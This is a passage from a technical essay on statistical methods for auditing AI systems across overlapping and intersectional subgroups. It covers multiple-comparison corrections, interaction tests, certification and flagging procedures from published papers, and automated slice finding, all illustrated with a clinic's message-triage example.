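Tests of overlapping subgroups are not independent. A second-language voice message sent at night belongs to three of the clinic's pairs, so a few chance misses among such messages lower three p-values together. All ten tests also share a reference group, so if that group happens to contain few misses, every gap looks larger.

This kind of dependence does little harm to the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the method keeps its guarantee under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a high result in one test makes high results in the others more likely. Their theorem covers comparisons of many treatments with a single control, which closely resemble the clinic's tests.

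Tests of interaction can violate the condition. The three-way interaction is the two-way interaction between language and voice at night minus the same interaction by day. The four daytime miss rates, such as the rate for second-language voice messages, therefore have opposite signs in the formulas for the three-way interaction and the daytime two-way interaction. If all eight cells are equally noisy, these two estimates have a correlation of −0.7. An evaluator who tests both in one family should use Holm's method or resampling.

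Bonferroni and Holm remain valid for overlapping subgroups but are stricter than necessary. If all ten tests were copies of one another, Bonferroni would allow a false alarm in 0.5% of audits instead of 5%. Westfall and Young's resampling method recovers some of the lost power by measuring the dependence in the data:

1. Calculate a standardised gap for each subgroup, meaning the gap divided by its standard error.
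2. Shuffle the outcomes (missed or caught) among the messages, leaving each message's traits in place. This removes any link between traits and misses but preserves the overlaps.
3. Recalculate all ten standardised gaps and record the largest.
4. Repeat several thousand times.
5. Report a subgroup if its observed gap exceeds the largest shuffled gap in at least 95% of the repetitions.

If every two of the ten tests had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value cut-off would be about 0.007 instead of 0.005, so the test with a p-value of 0.006 would pass in addition to those that pass under Bonferroni. With a correlation of 0.9, the cut-off would be about 0.019, and the test with a p-value of 0.016 would pass too. The evaluator can gain a little more power by working in steps, as Holm's method does, dropping each subgroup found and recalculating the largest gap among the rest. *The sequential rejection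 principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that such stepwise versions keep the guarantee under mild conditions.

Shuffling outcomes freely is wrong for a test of interaction, because it also removes each trait's separate effect, and the null hypothesis allows those effects. The evaluator can instead simulate misses from a fitted model that has separate effects but no interaction. If many prompts come from one template, the resampling has to keep them together.

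*meval*, a toolbox for medical-imaging audits (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), already offers a simpler combination. It applies Holm's correction to permutation tests and lets the user set a minimum subgroup size and a maximum depth. To limit the number of tests, it compares each subgroup only with cases that differ on every trait in its definition, so second-language voice messages would be compared only with first-language typed ones. This measures the gap between those two groups but cannot show an interaction, because it leaves out second-language typed messages and first-language voice messages.

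### Testing combinations only after single traits

Ordered testing reduces the number of tests by testing a combination of traits only where a single trait has already shown an effect. In its strictest form, the evaluator fixes the order of the hypotheses in advance and tests each at the full 5% level until one result is not significant. This controls the family-wise error rate without dividing the 5% among the tests, because a false finding can occur only if the first true null hypothesis in the sequence is rejected, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

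Ordered testing works for the clinic's original system. The miss rate is 5.8% for voice messages and 2.4% for typed ones, a gap large enough that the evaluator would go on to test the combinations. The method fails for the other system in the opening example, which missed 10% of messages with exactly one of the two traits and none of the rest, so every single-trait rate is 5%. With 2,500 messages per cell, the single-trait tests would show no significant difference in more than 95% of samples, and the evaluator would stop. A direct test of the interaction would detect it almost every time, because the estimate is more than 20 standard errors from zero. Collecting more messages would not help the ordered procedure, because there is no average effect to detect.

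Evidence for Action, an American programme that funds health research, advises researchers to test directly for a difference in an intersectional subgroup when theory predicts one, rather than starting with a joint test of all groups.

An evaluator who still wants to favour some tests can divide the 5% unequally. For example, the clinic could use 0.004 for each of the ten pairs and 0.002 for each of the five single traits, for a total of 0.05. The two pairs that were significant under Bonferroni would remain so, and crossovers would be as likely to be detected as other patterns.

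### Comparisons left out of the count

The clinic's table has ten tests, but the evaluator may have looked at more. With three error metrics, three thresholds and two interaction scales, ten pairs would give 180 possible tests. Gelman (2018) stresses in *People are missing the point on Wansink* that potential comparisons matter even when a researcher ran only one analysis and had no intention of fishing, if different data would have suggested a different analysis.

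Gelman and colleagues describe a survey in which 52% of babies born to "very attractive" people were girls, against 44% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. The researcher could have divided the attractiveness scale at a different point or used another wave of the survey. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons, which would lower the Bonferroni cut-off to 0.0025.

Whether an audit finds a significant disparity can depend on the metric. Sutariya and Petersen audited a skin-cancer classifier and found that accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but found no significant difference in how well the scores ranked malignant lesions above benign ones. They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to how common cancer was in each subgroup. Both results are informative, but if an evaluator reported only one, readers' impression of the classifier would depend heavily on which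 one it was.

Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, uses the term "null hacking" for choices that make a finding disappear. The example is a study of antidepressant use in pregnancy and autism in children. One method of adjustment gave a hazard ratio of 1.59 (interval 1.17 to 2.17). Another gave a slightly higher ratio, 1.61, but the result was no longer statistically significant because the interval, 0.997 to 2.59, included 1.

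The choice of interaction scale is a hidden comparison that no correction can fix. Suppose each cell has 2,500 urgent messages and the clinic's true miss rates were 2%, 4%, 5% and 7%, so the effects add exactly. A test for additive interaction would give a false alarm about 5% of the time. A test for rate-ratio interaction would be significant in about 41% of samples, or about 94% with 10,000 messages per cell. These ratio interactions are real, because two traits that each have an effect must interact on at least one of the two scales. An evaluator who chooses the scale after seeing the results can therefore find an interaction in almost any large dataset, and can often choose its direction too. For example, the clinic's original 9% is worse than addition predicts but better than multiplication predicts.

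The evaluator should therefore choose the scale to suit the decision and record it before testing. Metrics and thresholds are easier to handle because the plan can either name one of each for the main analysis or include them all in the family of tests. With Westfall and Young's method, adding neighbouring thresholds reduces power only slightly because their results are so strongly correlated.

### The dispute over correcting at all

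Some epidemiologists reject correction altogether. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that reducing false alarms means missing more real effects, and that scientists should not be so afraid of leads that turn out wrong. Rothman also objected that correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever we observe. In Rothman's view, this contradicts the premise of empirical research that nature follows regular laws.

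The point about missed effects is correct. The point about the universal null is weaker because, as Frane replies, Bonferroni's guarantee holds even if only some of the null hypotheses are true. *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons* (Savitz and Olshan, 1998) defends the narrower position stated in its title. That position seems right for an evaluator who publishes every subgroup's rate and case count without singling any out, though readers will probably look for the worst number themselves.

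The best-known warning against analysing subgroups without correction comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. In the first five weeks, 804 patients given aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 given a placebo. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, editors at the *Lancet* wanted a table of subgroups, and the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared patients by astrological sign. Aspirin showed no benefit among patients born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths compared with 147 on placebo. Among patients born under the other ten signs, there were 654 deaths with aspirin and 869 with placebo.

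The difference between the two groups of signs would pass many significance tests, with a p-value of about 0.002 when recalculated from the published effects. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and multiplying by 66 brings the p-value above 0.1. A table by EBCTCG, a collaboration on breast-cancer trials, reports a similar result from ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. The benefit looked far larger for Leos than for anyone else when the analysis counted deaths up to the day after treatment began, but only Scorpios benefited significantly when it counted deaths in the first week.

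Few people would be misled by the star-sign result, because nobody believes that star signs affect whether aspirin works. But in ISIS-2, aspirin also appeared not to help patients with diabetes. The evidence for that was about as strong as for the star signs, and a doctor could easily have believed it. Subgroup differences in AI audits are usually plausible too. For example, it is easy to explain why a system might fail more often on accented speech, which makes a chance result for that group harder to dismiss.

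A third position is to replace correction with a multilevel model, which shrinks noisy subgroup estimates towards one another. Greenland and Robins (1991), whom Gelman and colleagues quote, called multiple comparisons an "opportunity to improve our estimates". Corrections leave each estimate where it was and demand more evidence, whereas a multilevel model moves the estimates. For two groups with the same standard error *s*, it multiplies the number of standard errors between them by

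1 / √(1 + *s*²/*t*²),

where *t* is the spread of the true effects. If *t* is half of *s*, a raw difference has to reach 4.4 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as clear. If *t* is much larger than *s*, hardly anything changes. The strictness depends on how much the groups really vary and not on how many the evaluator tests.

Gelman and colleagues simulated test coaching in eight schools where its true effects differed only slightly. Uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. They think errors of sign and size matter more than false rejections of a null hypothesis, because two groups are almost never exactly equal. An evaluator can partly meet that objection by testing whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, such as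 the clinic's 3 points, rather than zero.

The simulated schools fitted the model well because their true effects came from a single bell curve. One badly served cell among many ordinary ones would not fit that curve, and shrinkage could hide the cell. Greenland and Hofman also prefer multilevel models to both extremes, but note that these models do not by themselves account for how much harm each mistake does.

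### Screening and certification

Suppose an audit tests 100 subgroups, the system harms ten of them, and each uncorrected test has 80% power. Without correction, the audit finds eight of the ten on average and raises 4.5 false alarms. With Bonferroni correction, it raises almost no false alarms but finds only two of the ten. Correction is then worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed harm. If the system harms just one of the 100 subgroups, correction prevents about five false alarms but misses 0.6 more harms on average, so it is worthwhile if a false alarm is more than an eighth as bad as a missed harm.

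Screening means looking for subgroups to examine further. If a false alarm only requires the clinic to run a few hundred extra test messages, while a missed harm leaves urgent messages unread, the evaluator should tolerate more false alarms. Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening because it limits the share of follow-up work spent on false alarms. Benjamini and Hochberg name screening as one of its uses. At a 10% rate, their method would report all six of the clinic's uncorrected findings. Greenland and Hofman would reserve Bonferroni for cases where true effects are rare and false alarms are vastly worse than missed effects for everyone with a stake in the result.

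Certifying a subgroup means claiming that the system is good enough for it, so the more serious mistake is to certify a subgroup that the system fails. For this reason, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) controls the false discovery rate when flagging subgroups with high false-positive rates, but requires bounds that hold for all the subgroups at once when certifying.

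Failing to flag a subgroup does not show that its miss rate is below the 8% limit. The clinic's four pairs with p-values from 0.11 to 0.80 may contain too few messages to be flagged, and a stricter correction would leave even more pairs unflagged. Certifying a single pair requires the pessimist test described earlier, which needs at least 36 urgent messages without a miss to show a rate below the limit. If the clinic wants to publish a list of certified subgroups, chosen from ten, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is above the limit, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum to 64 messages per subgroup.

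The clinic needs no correction if it will deploy the system only when all ten subgroups pass. If any subgroup is really above 8%, the clinic can approve the system only if that subgroup passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. But good systems will often fail. If each of ten adequately served subgroups has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time, so the clinic would need far more messages per subgroup.

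## Audit tests for many overlapping subgroups

Cherian and Candès developed one procedure for certifying subgroups and another for flagging them. Both need only test cases and the system's outputs. They measure a gap, defined here as a subgroup's failure rate minus a target. The target can be a fixed number, such as the clinic's 8% limit, or a rate estimated from the same data, such as the reference group's.

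### Certifying many subgroups at once

For certification, the procedure calculates a bound on each subgroup's gap. In large samples, there is a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct, so an evaluator can quote any of them, even one chosen after seeing the results.

A bootstrap sets the width of the bounds. The evaluator resamples the test data many times, records the largest error across all subgroups in each resample, and finds the value that this largest error exceeds in only 5% of resamples. Tiny subgroups produce such large raw errors that an allowance wide enough for them would be useless for larger subgroups, so Cherian and Candès first scale each error by the subgroup's size. In the version they recommend, the allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as in an ordinary confidence interval, for subgroups above a minimum share of the data that the evaluator sets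 (1% in their examples). Below that minimum, the allowance grows much faster as subgroups get smaller, and a subgroup at half the minimum share gets an allowance four times as wide as one at the minimum.

For the clinic's four cells, a normal approximation to this procedure gives upper bounds on the miss rate of 2.6%, 5.1%, 6.8% and 12.6%. The evaluator can certify the first three cells as below 8%, but not the fourth, second-language voice messages, where the measured rate is 9%.

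The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, bounds designed to all hold at once in 90% of audits did so in 84% of audits with 100 cases and 88% of audits with 1,600.

### Flagging subgroups above a tolerance

The flagging procedure has four steps:

1. Bootstrap the test data several hundred times, recalculating every subgroup's gap each time.
2. For each subgroup, measure how far the recalculated gaps lie from the original one, ignoring the sign, and take the median distance. Divide it by 0.6745 to get a standard error, since half of a bell curve lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre. A few wild resamples hardly affect a median.
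3. Subtract the tolerance from the observed gap and divide by the standard error. The p-value is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value at least this high.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the p-values and flag the subgroups that pass.

The table applies this to the clinic, using the reference group's miss rate as the target. The standard errors come from the usual formula, and bootstrapping would give close to the same values.

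| Subgroup | Gap | Standard error | p-value, no tolerance | p-value, 3-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language, voice | 7.0 points | 2.0 | 0.0003 | 0.024 |
| All voice | 3.8 points | 0.8 | Below 0.0001 | 0.15 |
| First-language, voice | 3.0 points | 0.8 | Below 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| All second-language | 2.5 points | 0.5 | Below 0.0001 | 0.88 |
| Second-language, typed | 2.0 points | 0.5 | Below 0.0001 | 0.98 |

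Without a tolerance, the evaluator would flag all five subgroups. With a tolerance of 3 points and a false discovery rate of 10%, the evaluator flags none, because the smallest p-value is above the cut-off of 0.02. If the plan had listed only the three cells, the cut-off would have been 0.033 and the evaluator would have flagged second-language voice messages.

Cherian and Candès applied the procedure to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, in about 50 subgroups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for subgroups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average and flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25. They also looked for subgroups in which high-risk labels were wrong unusually often, and flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

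Those three groups are nested, so there may be only one problem. If the label worked badly only for white women under 25, those failures could still push the average for all women past the tolerance. The flag for women would then count as correct, because the false discovery rate depends on each subgroup's average, not on where the failures occur within it.

### Why the method tolerates overlap

When subgroups share no cases and the target is a fixed number, their sampling errors are independent, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate. When subgroups overlap, the method still controls this rate in large samples if no two errors are negatively correlated. Cherian and Candès prove that this condition holds for yes-or-no outcomes.

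Suppose two overlapping subgroups have failure rates *a* and *b*. A case in both subgroups that fails is above their averages by 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*, so it adds (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) to the covariance. A case in both that succeeds is below the averages by *a* and *b*, so it adds *ab*. Neither product can be negative, so the covariance cannot be negative.

Graded outcomes can break this pattern. Suppose the clinic measures delays instead of misses, and the average delay is 2 hours for voice messages and 6 hours for second-language messages. If messages with both traits are delayed 4 hours, their delay is above one average and below the other, so each message adds (4 − 2)(4 − 6) = −4. The Benjamini–Hochberg method may still work, but the proof no longer applies.

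The proof also assumes that the evaluator knows the target in advance. Estimating it from a reference cell outside all the tested subgroups does no harm, because an error in that cell's rate moves every gap in the same direction. Estimating it from the overall average can do harm, because gaps can then move in opposite directions. For example, if half the cases come from men and half from women, women's gap from the average is always the exact opposite of men's. Cherian and Candès still expect the method to work. In 1,000 simulated audits of income predictions, including some with an estimated average, the false discovery rate stayed well below the permitted 10%. However, this was not a hard test, because few groups had gaps close to the tolerance, where false flags are most likely.

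### Small subgroups

The flagging procedure can fail badly in tiny subgroups. If a subgroup consists of one message and the system misses it, the subgroup's miss rate is 100% in every resample that contains that message. With a fixed target, the estimated standard error and the p-value are both zero, so the evaluator would flag this subgroup even after correcting for multiple tests, whatever the correction.

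Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian test for small subgroups. The evaluator starts with a flat prior and updates it with the failures and successes inside and outside the subgroup. The evaluator then draws many plausible pairs of rates, calculates the gap for each, and reports a violation if the middle 95% of the gaps excludes zero. The clinic's smallest cell needs this test because its 18 misses fall below the threshold of 30. Its gap from all other messages is 6.3 points, with an interval of about 3.1 to 11.1, which excludes zero, so the evaluator reports a violation.

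These intervals, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as calibrated for any sample size, are calibrated only on average over the prior distribution of failure rates. A flat prior works poorly for rare failures. Suppose a system misses 2.8% of messages in every subgroup. In a subgroup of 20 messages, two misses are enough for the test to report a violation, because the prior raises the estimated rate from 10% to nearly 14%. Two or more misses occur by chance in about 11% of such samples, although the test's nominal false-alarm rate is 5%. An exact test would require three misses. Using a prior based on past results, which Ferrara and colleagues allow, would also reduce the problem. Both tests handle one subgroup at a time, so the evaluator still has to correct for the number of subgroups.

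The *meval* toolbox by Sutariya and Petersen uses permutation tests, which suit small samples better. For each subgroup, it shuffles cases between that subgroup and the group that differs on every defining trait, then checks how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. It divides each difference by its standard error before comparing them. Otherwise, the test could flag groups that have equal averages but different spreads. For yes-or-no failures, two groups with the same failure rate have the same distribution, so the test keeps its false-positive rate at the chosen level even in very small groups. Holm's correction then accounts for the number of subgroups.

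Fixing the comparison group in advance also prevents an evaluator from choosing whichever comparison looks worst. But the result still depends on the metric, as it did in the skin-cancer audit. Sutariya and Petersen tested a chest X-ray classifier on 1,757 images and found a significant difference between racial groups in how often it correctly withheld the label "no finding" from images that showed disease, but found none in how well its scores ranked images. The same decision threshold produced a different balance of errors in each group, which suggests adjusting the threshold before retraining the model.

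### Why a tolerance is better than exact equality

Both the size-adaptive test and *meval* start from the null hypothesis that two rates are exactly equal. This is hardly ever true, and a large enough sample will lead the test to reject it, however small the gap. With a million messages in each group, miss rates of 2.0% and 2.1% would differ by five standard errors, although the gap is one extra miss per thousand messages. If the test instead allows a tolerance of 3 points, more data makes it easier both to flag gaps above the tolerance and to certify those below it.

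With small samples, an evaluator may make the opposite mistake and treat a lack of evidence for a gap as evidence of equality. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds this mistake into its certification procedure, which certifies fairness whenever a test fails to reject the hypothesis that the gaps are zero. Suppose an evaluator has only 20 messages from the clinic's cell with a 9% miss rate and uses an exact test to compare them with a known rate of 2%. The test would find no significant difference in 73% of such samples, and under this rule the evaluator would certify the cell each time, even though its miss rate is 4.5 times the known rate.

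The null hypothesis for a sound certificate, as in the pessimist test, is that the gap exceeds the tolerance. Cherian and Candès describe a version for gaps in either direction, which uses two one-sided tests and certifies a subgroup only if the data rule out both a gap above the tolerance and a gap below minus the tolerance. For second-language typed messages, the clinic's gap is 2.0 points and its one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.8, so this cell passes a 3-point tolerance if tested alone. First-language voice messages have a gap of exactly 3.0 points, so the evaluator can neither certify nor flag them.

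Tang and colleagues' certificate uses empirical likelihood, which is more useful than the certificate itself. The technique tests whether a hypothetical gap is plausible by finding how unevenly the test cases must be weighted to produce it. If slightly uneven weights are enough, the data are compatible with that gap. This gives p-values and confidence intervals without resampling or a separate estimate of the standard error.

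Tang and colleagues simulated data with 2,000 to 8,000 cases in 2, 5 or 10 separate groups. Their 95% empirical likelihood regions contained all the true gaps 94–95% of the time, compared with 89–93% for a bootstrap from Cherian and Candès. Tang and colleagues tested the unscaled bootstrap, not the recommended version. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, the bootstrap took 50 minutes, the standard empirical likelihood method 28 minutes and a simplified version about 2 seconds. These times appear to cover 2,000 simulated audits, so a single bootstrap audit would take about 1.5 seconds, and speed is a weak reason to switch from the bootstrap.

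To flag subgroups, Tang and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method to their p-values, but their proof that this controls the false discovery rate covers only groups that do not overlap. Cherian and Candès's argument for overlapping groups with yes-or-no outcomes probably applies too, because in large samples both methods rank the evidence in a subgroup by the same standardised gap.

### Tests designed around a tolerance

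*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) uses empirical likelihood to test directly whether a gap exceeds a tolerance. It uses "certification" to mean proving a violation, whereas Cherian and Candès use it to mean showing that performance is adequate. Its method for proving violations, constrained empirical likelihood, limits false alarms to 5% in large samples when the true gap equals the tolerance, and the rate falls towards zero for smaller gaps. The paper also proposes two screening tests, split and adjusted split empirical likelihood, which produce more false alarms but miss fewer violations.

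They compared these methods with an ordinary t-test by simulating 1,000 cases split into 26 separate groups, or about 38 per group. The outcome was a score with a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method at 5% and repeated each setting 100 times. The table gives the results for scores that followed a bell curve.

| | Constrained | t-test | Split | Adjusted split |
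|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits with a false flag, no gaps | 0% | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| Audits with a false flag, every gap at the tolerance | 5% | 3% | 27% | 90% |
| Violations found, every gap 0.20 above the tolerance | 12% | 9% | 18% | 46% |
| Violations found, every gap 0.50 above the tolerance | 91% | 90% | 89% | 95% |

The constrained method had a clearer advantage over the t-test when scores were skewed. When every gap was 0.10 above the tolerance, it found 60% of the violations, compared with 28% for the t-test. This advantage matters more for measures such as response time, where a few values are very large, than for misses, which are either yes or no.

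The screening tests find more of the smaller violations, partly because they add random alarms. They split each subgroup in half, pair the cases, and use both the differences and the sums within pairs. The differences contain no information about the gap, because both cases come from the same subgroup, but they trigger an alarm in 5% of large subgroups whatever the system does. The sums are informative and count only if they exceed the tolerance at the 8% level.

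In a large subgroup, Tang and colleagues' formula for the adjusted version is equivalent to running a one-sided test at the 8% level, then raising an alarm at random in 5% of the cases where that test raises none. When the true gap equals the tolerance, the total false-alarm rate is 12.6%. An ordinary one-sided test at the 12.6% level would do better. It would detect a true gap two standard errors above the tolerance 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the adjusted version.

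The same 8% threshold largely explains the 90% in the table. If each of 26 groups has an 8% chance of exceeding it, at least one will do so in 89% of audits. The Benjamini–Hochberg method gives little protection because, above the threshold, the adjusted version measures evidence against a gap of zero instead of against the tolerance. Tang and colleagues acknowledge having no guarantee for this combination. An evaluator who wants a more sensitive screen can use the constrained method and allow a higher false discovery rate, such as 10% or 20%.

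They also re-examined whether a COMPAS high-risk label was equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Among people with that label, they estimated with 90% confidence that the share who reoffended was at least 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants. The constrained method therefore finds a violation if the tolerance is 1 percentage point but not if it is 3, which is a good reason to choose the tolerance before seeing the data.

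Cherian and Candès had reported a lower bound of 1.9 points for the same comparison. Tang and colleagues present their higher figure as the stronger result, but they analysed 2,174 defendants, not 2,525, and treated the rate for white defendants as known, although they had estimated it from the same data. Cherian and Candès's bootstrap re-estimates that rate in every resample and so includes its sampling error. If the comparison group is as small and as variable as the subgroup, ignoring this error raises a test's false-alarm rate from a nominal 5% to about 12%.

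### Significant excess

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces the yes-or-no result of a test with a score called significant excess. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. It counts gaps in both directions and uses Ferrara and colleagues' intervals.

| Urgent messages | Gap from all others | 95% interval | Significant excess |
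|---|---|---|---|
| First-language, typed | −2.6 points | −3.4 to −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Second-language, typed | 1.5 points | 0.6 to 2.4 | 0.6 |
| First-language, voice | 2.4 points | 0.9 to 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Second-language, voice | 6.3 points | 3.1 to 11.1 | 3.1 |

Based on the interval, noise could account for up to about half of the 6.3-point gap for second-language voice messages, and the remaining 3.1 points are the excess. The system's overall score is the average across subgroups, here 1.6 points. Part of that score comes from the best-served patients. The average can also be low despite a serious problem, because adding many subgroups with a score of zero lowers it.

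A score of zero means that the interval includes a gap of zero, so the groups may be equal or the evaluator may have too little data to tell. If the clinic had only 11 second-language voice messages and the system missed one, the miss rate would still be 9%, but the excess would be zero. A developer can therefore lower this score by collecting less data. In German Credit, a small lending dataset, the average subgroup had about 16 training cases, and almost no gap in true positive rates was large enough to count.

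The distinction matters in practice because *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also uses the idea to train models. The training method does little to reduce gaps that could be noise. This avoids sacrificing accuracy to correct chance patterns, but the paper acknowledges that it can leave a real gap in a small subgroup almost unchanged.

A positive score does not prove a gap either. The score's intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so about one in twenty equally treated subgroups would score above zero by chance, and more would if the subgroups are small and failures are rare. The paper corrects for multiple comparisons, using the Benjamini–Hochberg method, only when it counts violations.

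### Testing interaction instead of a gap

All these methods test for gaps, not interaction, so they can flag System B from the earlier table even though its traits do not interact. A comparison with the reference group would also miss the 4-point interaction in System C.

The bootstrap procedure is easy to adapt to test for additive interaction. In each resample, the evaluator recalculates the four cell rates and computes p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 instead of the gap. The evaluator then calculates the standard error and p-value as before, but replaces the tolerance for gaps with one for interaction.

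The clinic's interaction is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.2. The p-value is 0.33 against the clinic's tolerance of 1 point, and still 0.18 against zero. The significant excess of this interaction would be zero, because its interval runs from −2.3 to 6.3 points.

Ferrara and colleagues prove a general result that covers any smooth function of the probabilities behind the counts. Additive interaction is such a function, so testing a single interaction in large samples needs no new theory. The large-sample approximation requires enough failures and successes in all four cells, not just in the cell with both traits.

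Controlling the false discovery rate across many interactions is harder. Cherian and Candès's proof works because a shared case moves both estimates in the same direction. In an interaction, two of the four rates are subtracted, so a shared case can raise one estimate and lower another, depending on how the evaluator defines the interactions.

The correlations cannot be negative if the evaluator measures every pairwise interaction with all other traits absent, as Katsoulis and colleagues do. For example, the interaction of language with voice and the interaction of language with night share two cells, the reference cell and the cell with second language only. The reference cell has a plus sign in both formulas, and the other has a minus sign in both. Any cell shared by two pairwise interactions has matching signs in this way, so Cherian and Candès's argument carries over to tests for harmful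 interaction.

Pooling over the other traits uses more of the data, but the Benjamini–Hochberg method is then no longer known to control the false discovery rate, because the estimates can be negatively correlated. Suppose that among both first-language and second-language speakers, a third of messages arrive by voice during the day, a third are typed during the day and a third are typed at night. If all miss rates are equal, the pooled estimates of the language–voice and language–night interactions have a correlation of −0.5. Holm's method is safer unless someone proves that Benjamini–Hochberg controls the rate in this case. It is also safer for lists that mix two-way and three-way interactions.

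The certification bounds also need some new work. For a short, fixed list of interactions with reasonably large cells, the evaluator can bootstrap the largest standardised error, which standard theory justifies. Cherian and Candès's theorem also covers infinite collections of subgroups, such as all possible age ranges, but it relies on scaling each error by the size of one subgroup. It does not carry over directly to interactions, because an interaction estimate becomes unstable if any of its four cells is tiny.

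The table compares the methods as their authors designed them, for gaps.

| Method | Task | Group structure | Small samples | Error guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherian and Candès: bounds | Certify that gaps are within a limit | Any overlap, including infinite collections | Bounds are wrong somewhat too often | All bounds correct at the stated rate, in large samples |
| Cherian and Candès: flags | Flag gaps above a tolerance | Separate groups, or overlapping groups with yes-or-no outcomes | Can flag a group on a single failure | False discovery rate, in large samples with a known target |
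| Ferrara and colleagues: size-adaptive test | Detect any gap from all other cases | One subgroup at a time | Flat prior gives too many false alarms when failures are rare | Error rate of each test, in large samples |
| Sutariya and Petersen: *meval* | Detect any gap from the group with none of the same traits | Any overlap | Reliable for yes-or-no outcomes, but with low power | Family-wise error rate |
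| Tang and colleagues: empirical likelihood | Flag gaps above a tolerance | Separate groups | Certificates of equality are unreliable | False discovery rate for flags, in large samples with a known target |
| Tang and colleagues: constrained test | Prove that a gap exceeds a tolerance | Separate groups | About 5% false flags with 38 cases per group | False discovery rate, in large samples with a known target |
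| Tang and colleagues: screening tests | Give early warning of violations | Separate groups | False flags in 18–90% of audits without violations | None across subgroups |
| *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*: significant excess | Score the part of a gap that noise cannot explain | Any overlap | Often zero, even if the gap is real | None across subgroups |

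## Searching for combinations that nobody listed in advance

The methods so far start from a list of subgroups. The clinic's evaluator can list patient traits that might matter, but messages also vary in length, format and topic. Few people would guess that a system misses, for example, long messages that are written in a second language and include a list of medicines. An evaluator who suspects such a problem but can't specify the subgroup has to search for it.

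Most searches work only if someone has recorded the relevant features. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that early search methods relied on metadata, which may not include the categories that matter. It is therefore worth labelling many features of each test case, even those that nobody suspects.

### Finding the worst subgroup by predicting failures

Kearns and colleagues, who studied fairness gerrymandering, turned the search into an ordinary machine-learning task. For the clinic, the evaluator would label each urgent message as missed or caught and train a simple rule to predict the label from the traits alone. No rule can do better than guessing if every subgroup has the same miss rate, so a rule that does better has picked out messages with an unusual miss rate.

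Kearns and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can always find the worst subgroup in time that grows polynomially with the number of traits, even if the subgroups are simple combinations such as "second-language and voice". Fast approximate methods often work, though, and the team used one to search a crime dataset with 18 protected traits. Their software, GerryFair, defines subgroups by weighted scores, so the subgroups it finds can be hard to describe in words.

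Worst-case hardness rarely matters for a small audit, because a computer can easily count the failures in all 59,048 subgroups defined by ten two-valued traits. It matters more for data such as a census dataset in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, where 12 traits, many with several values, define 56 million combinations. The paper uses a solver that searches over which traits to include and rules out large batches of combinations without checking each one. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no combination scores higher than the one it returns. Even when it ran out of time on weighted-score subgroups, it found larger violations than GerryFair did. An evaluator using GerryFair could therefore pass a system that has a subgroup whose violation exceeds the limit.

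The solver can maximise either Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted score or the maximum subgroup discrepancy. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) defines the latter as the largest difference between a subgroup's share of one set of cases and its share of another. Second-language voice messages make up 6.5% of the clinic's misses and 1.9% of its catches, a discrepancy of 4.6 points. The two scores always pick the same subgroup, because the discrepancy equals the size-weighted score divided by the product of the overall miss rate and the overall catch rate.

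Both scores give more weight to large groups, so the top result is again the clinic's first-language typed messages, with a discrepancy of 20.2 points. If the evaluator considers only subgroups that do worse than average, the search returns the group of all second-language messages rather than the cell with the 9% miss rate.

Němeček and colleagues prove that the sample needed to estimate the discrepancy grows only in proportion to the number of traits. With *k* two-valued traits, the true maximum exceeds the measured one by at most

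4 √[(2*k* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*N*]

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. But *N* is the size of the smaller set, which for the clinic means the number of misses. With ten traits, the evaluator would need about 78,000 misses to bring this margin down to 5 points with 95% confidence. The formula is cautious, so a smaller sample may do.

### Slice finding

Engineers who debug models call a subgroup a slice. Their search methods mostly return short descriptions of slices, such as "voice and second-language", but differ in how they weigh a slice's size against its failure rate.

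*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which compares the average error in a slice with the average in all other cases. It divides the difference by the typical spread of individual errors to get a standardised effect size. The search starts with single traits and moves on to combinations. It lists slices with fewer traits first, and larger slices first when the number of traits is the same. Each listed slice must pass a significance test and have an effect size above a threshold that the user sets. To limit false discoveries, the search has an error budget. Each test uses part of it, and each discovery adds to it.

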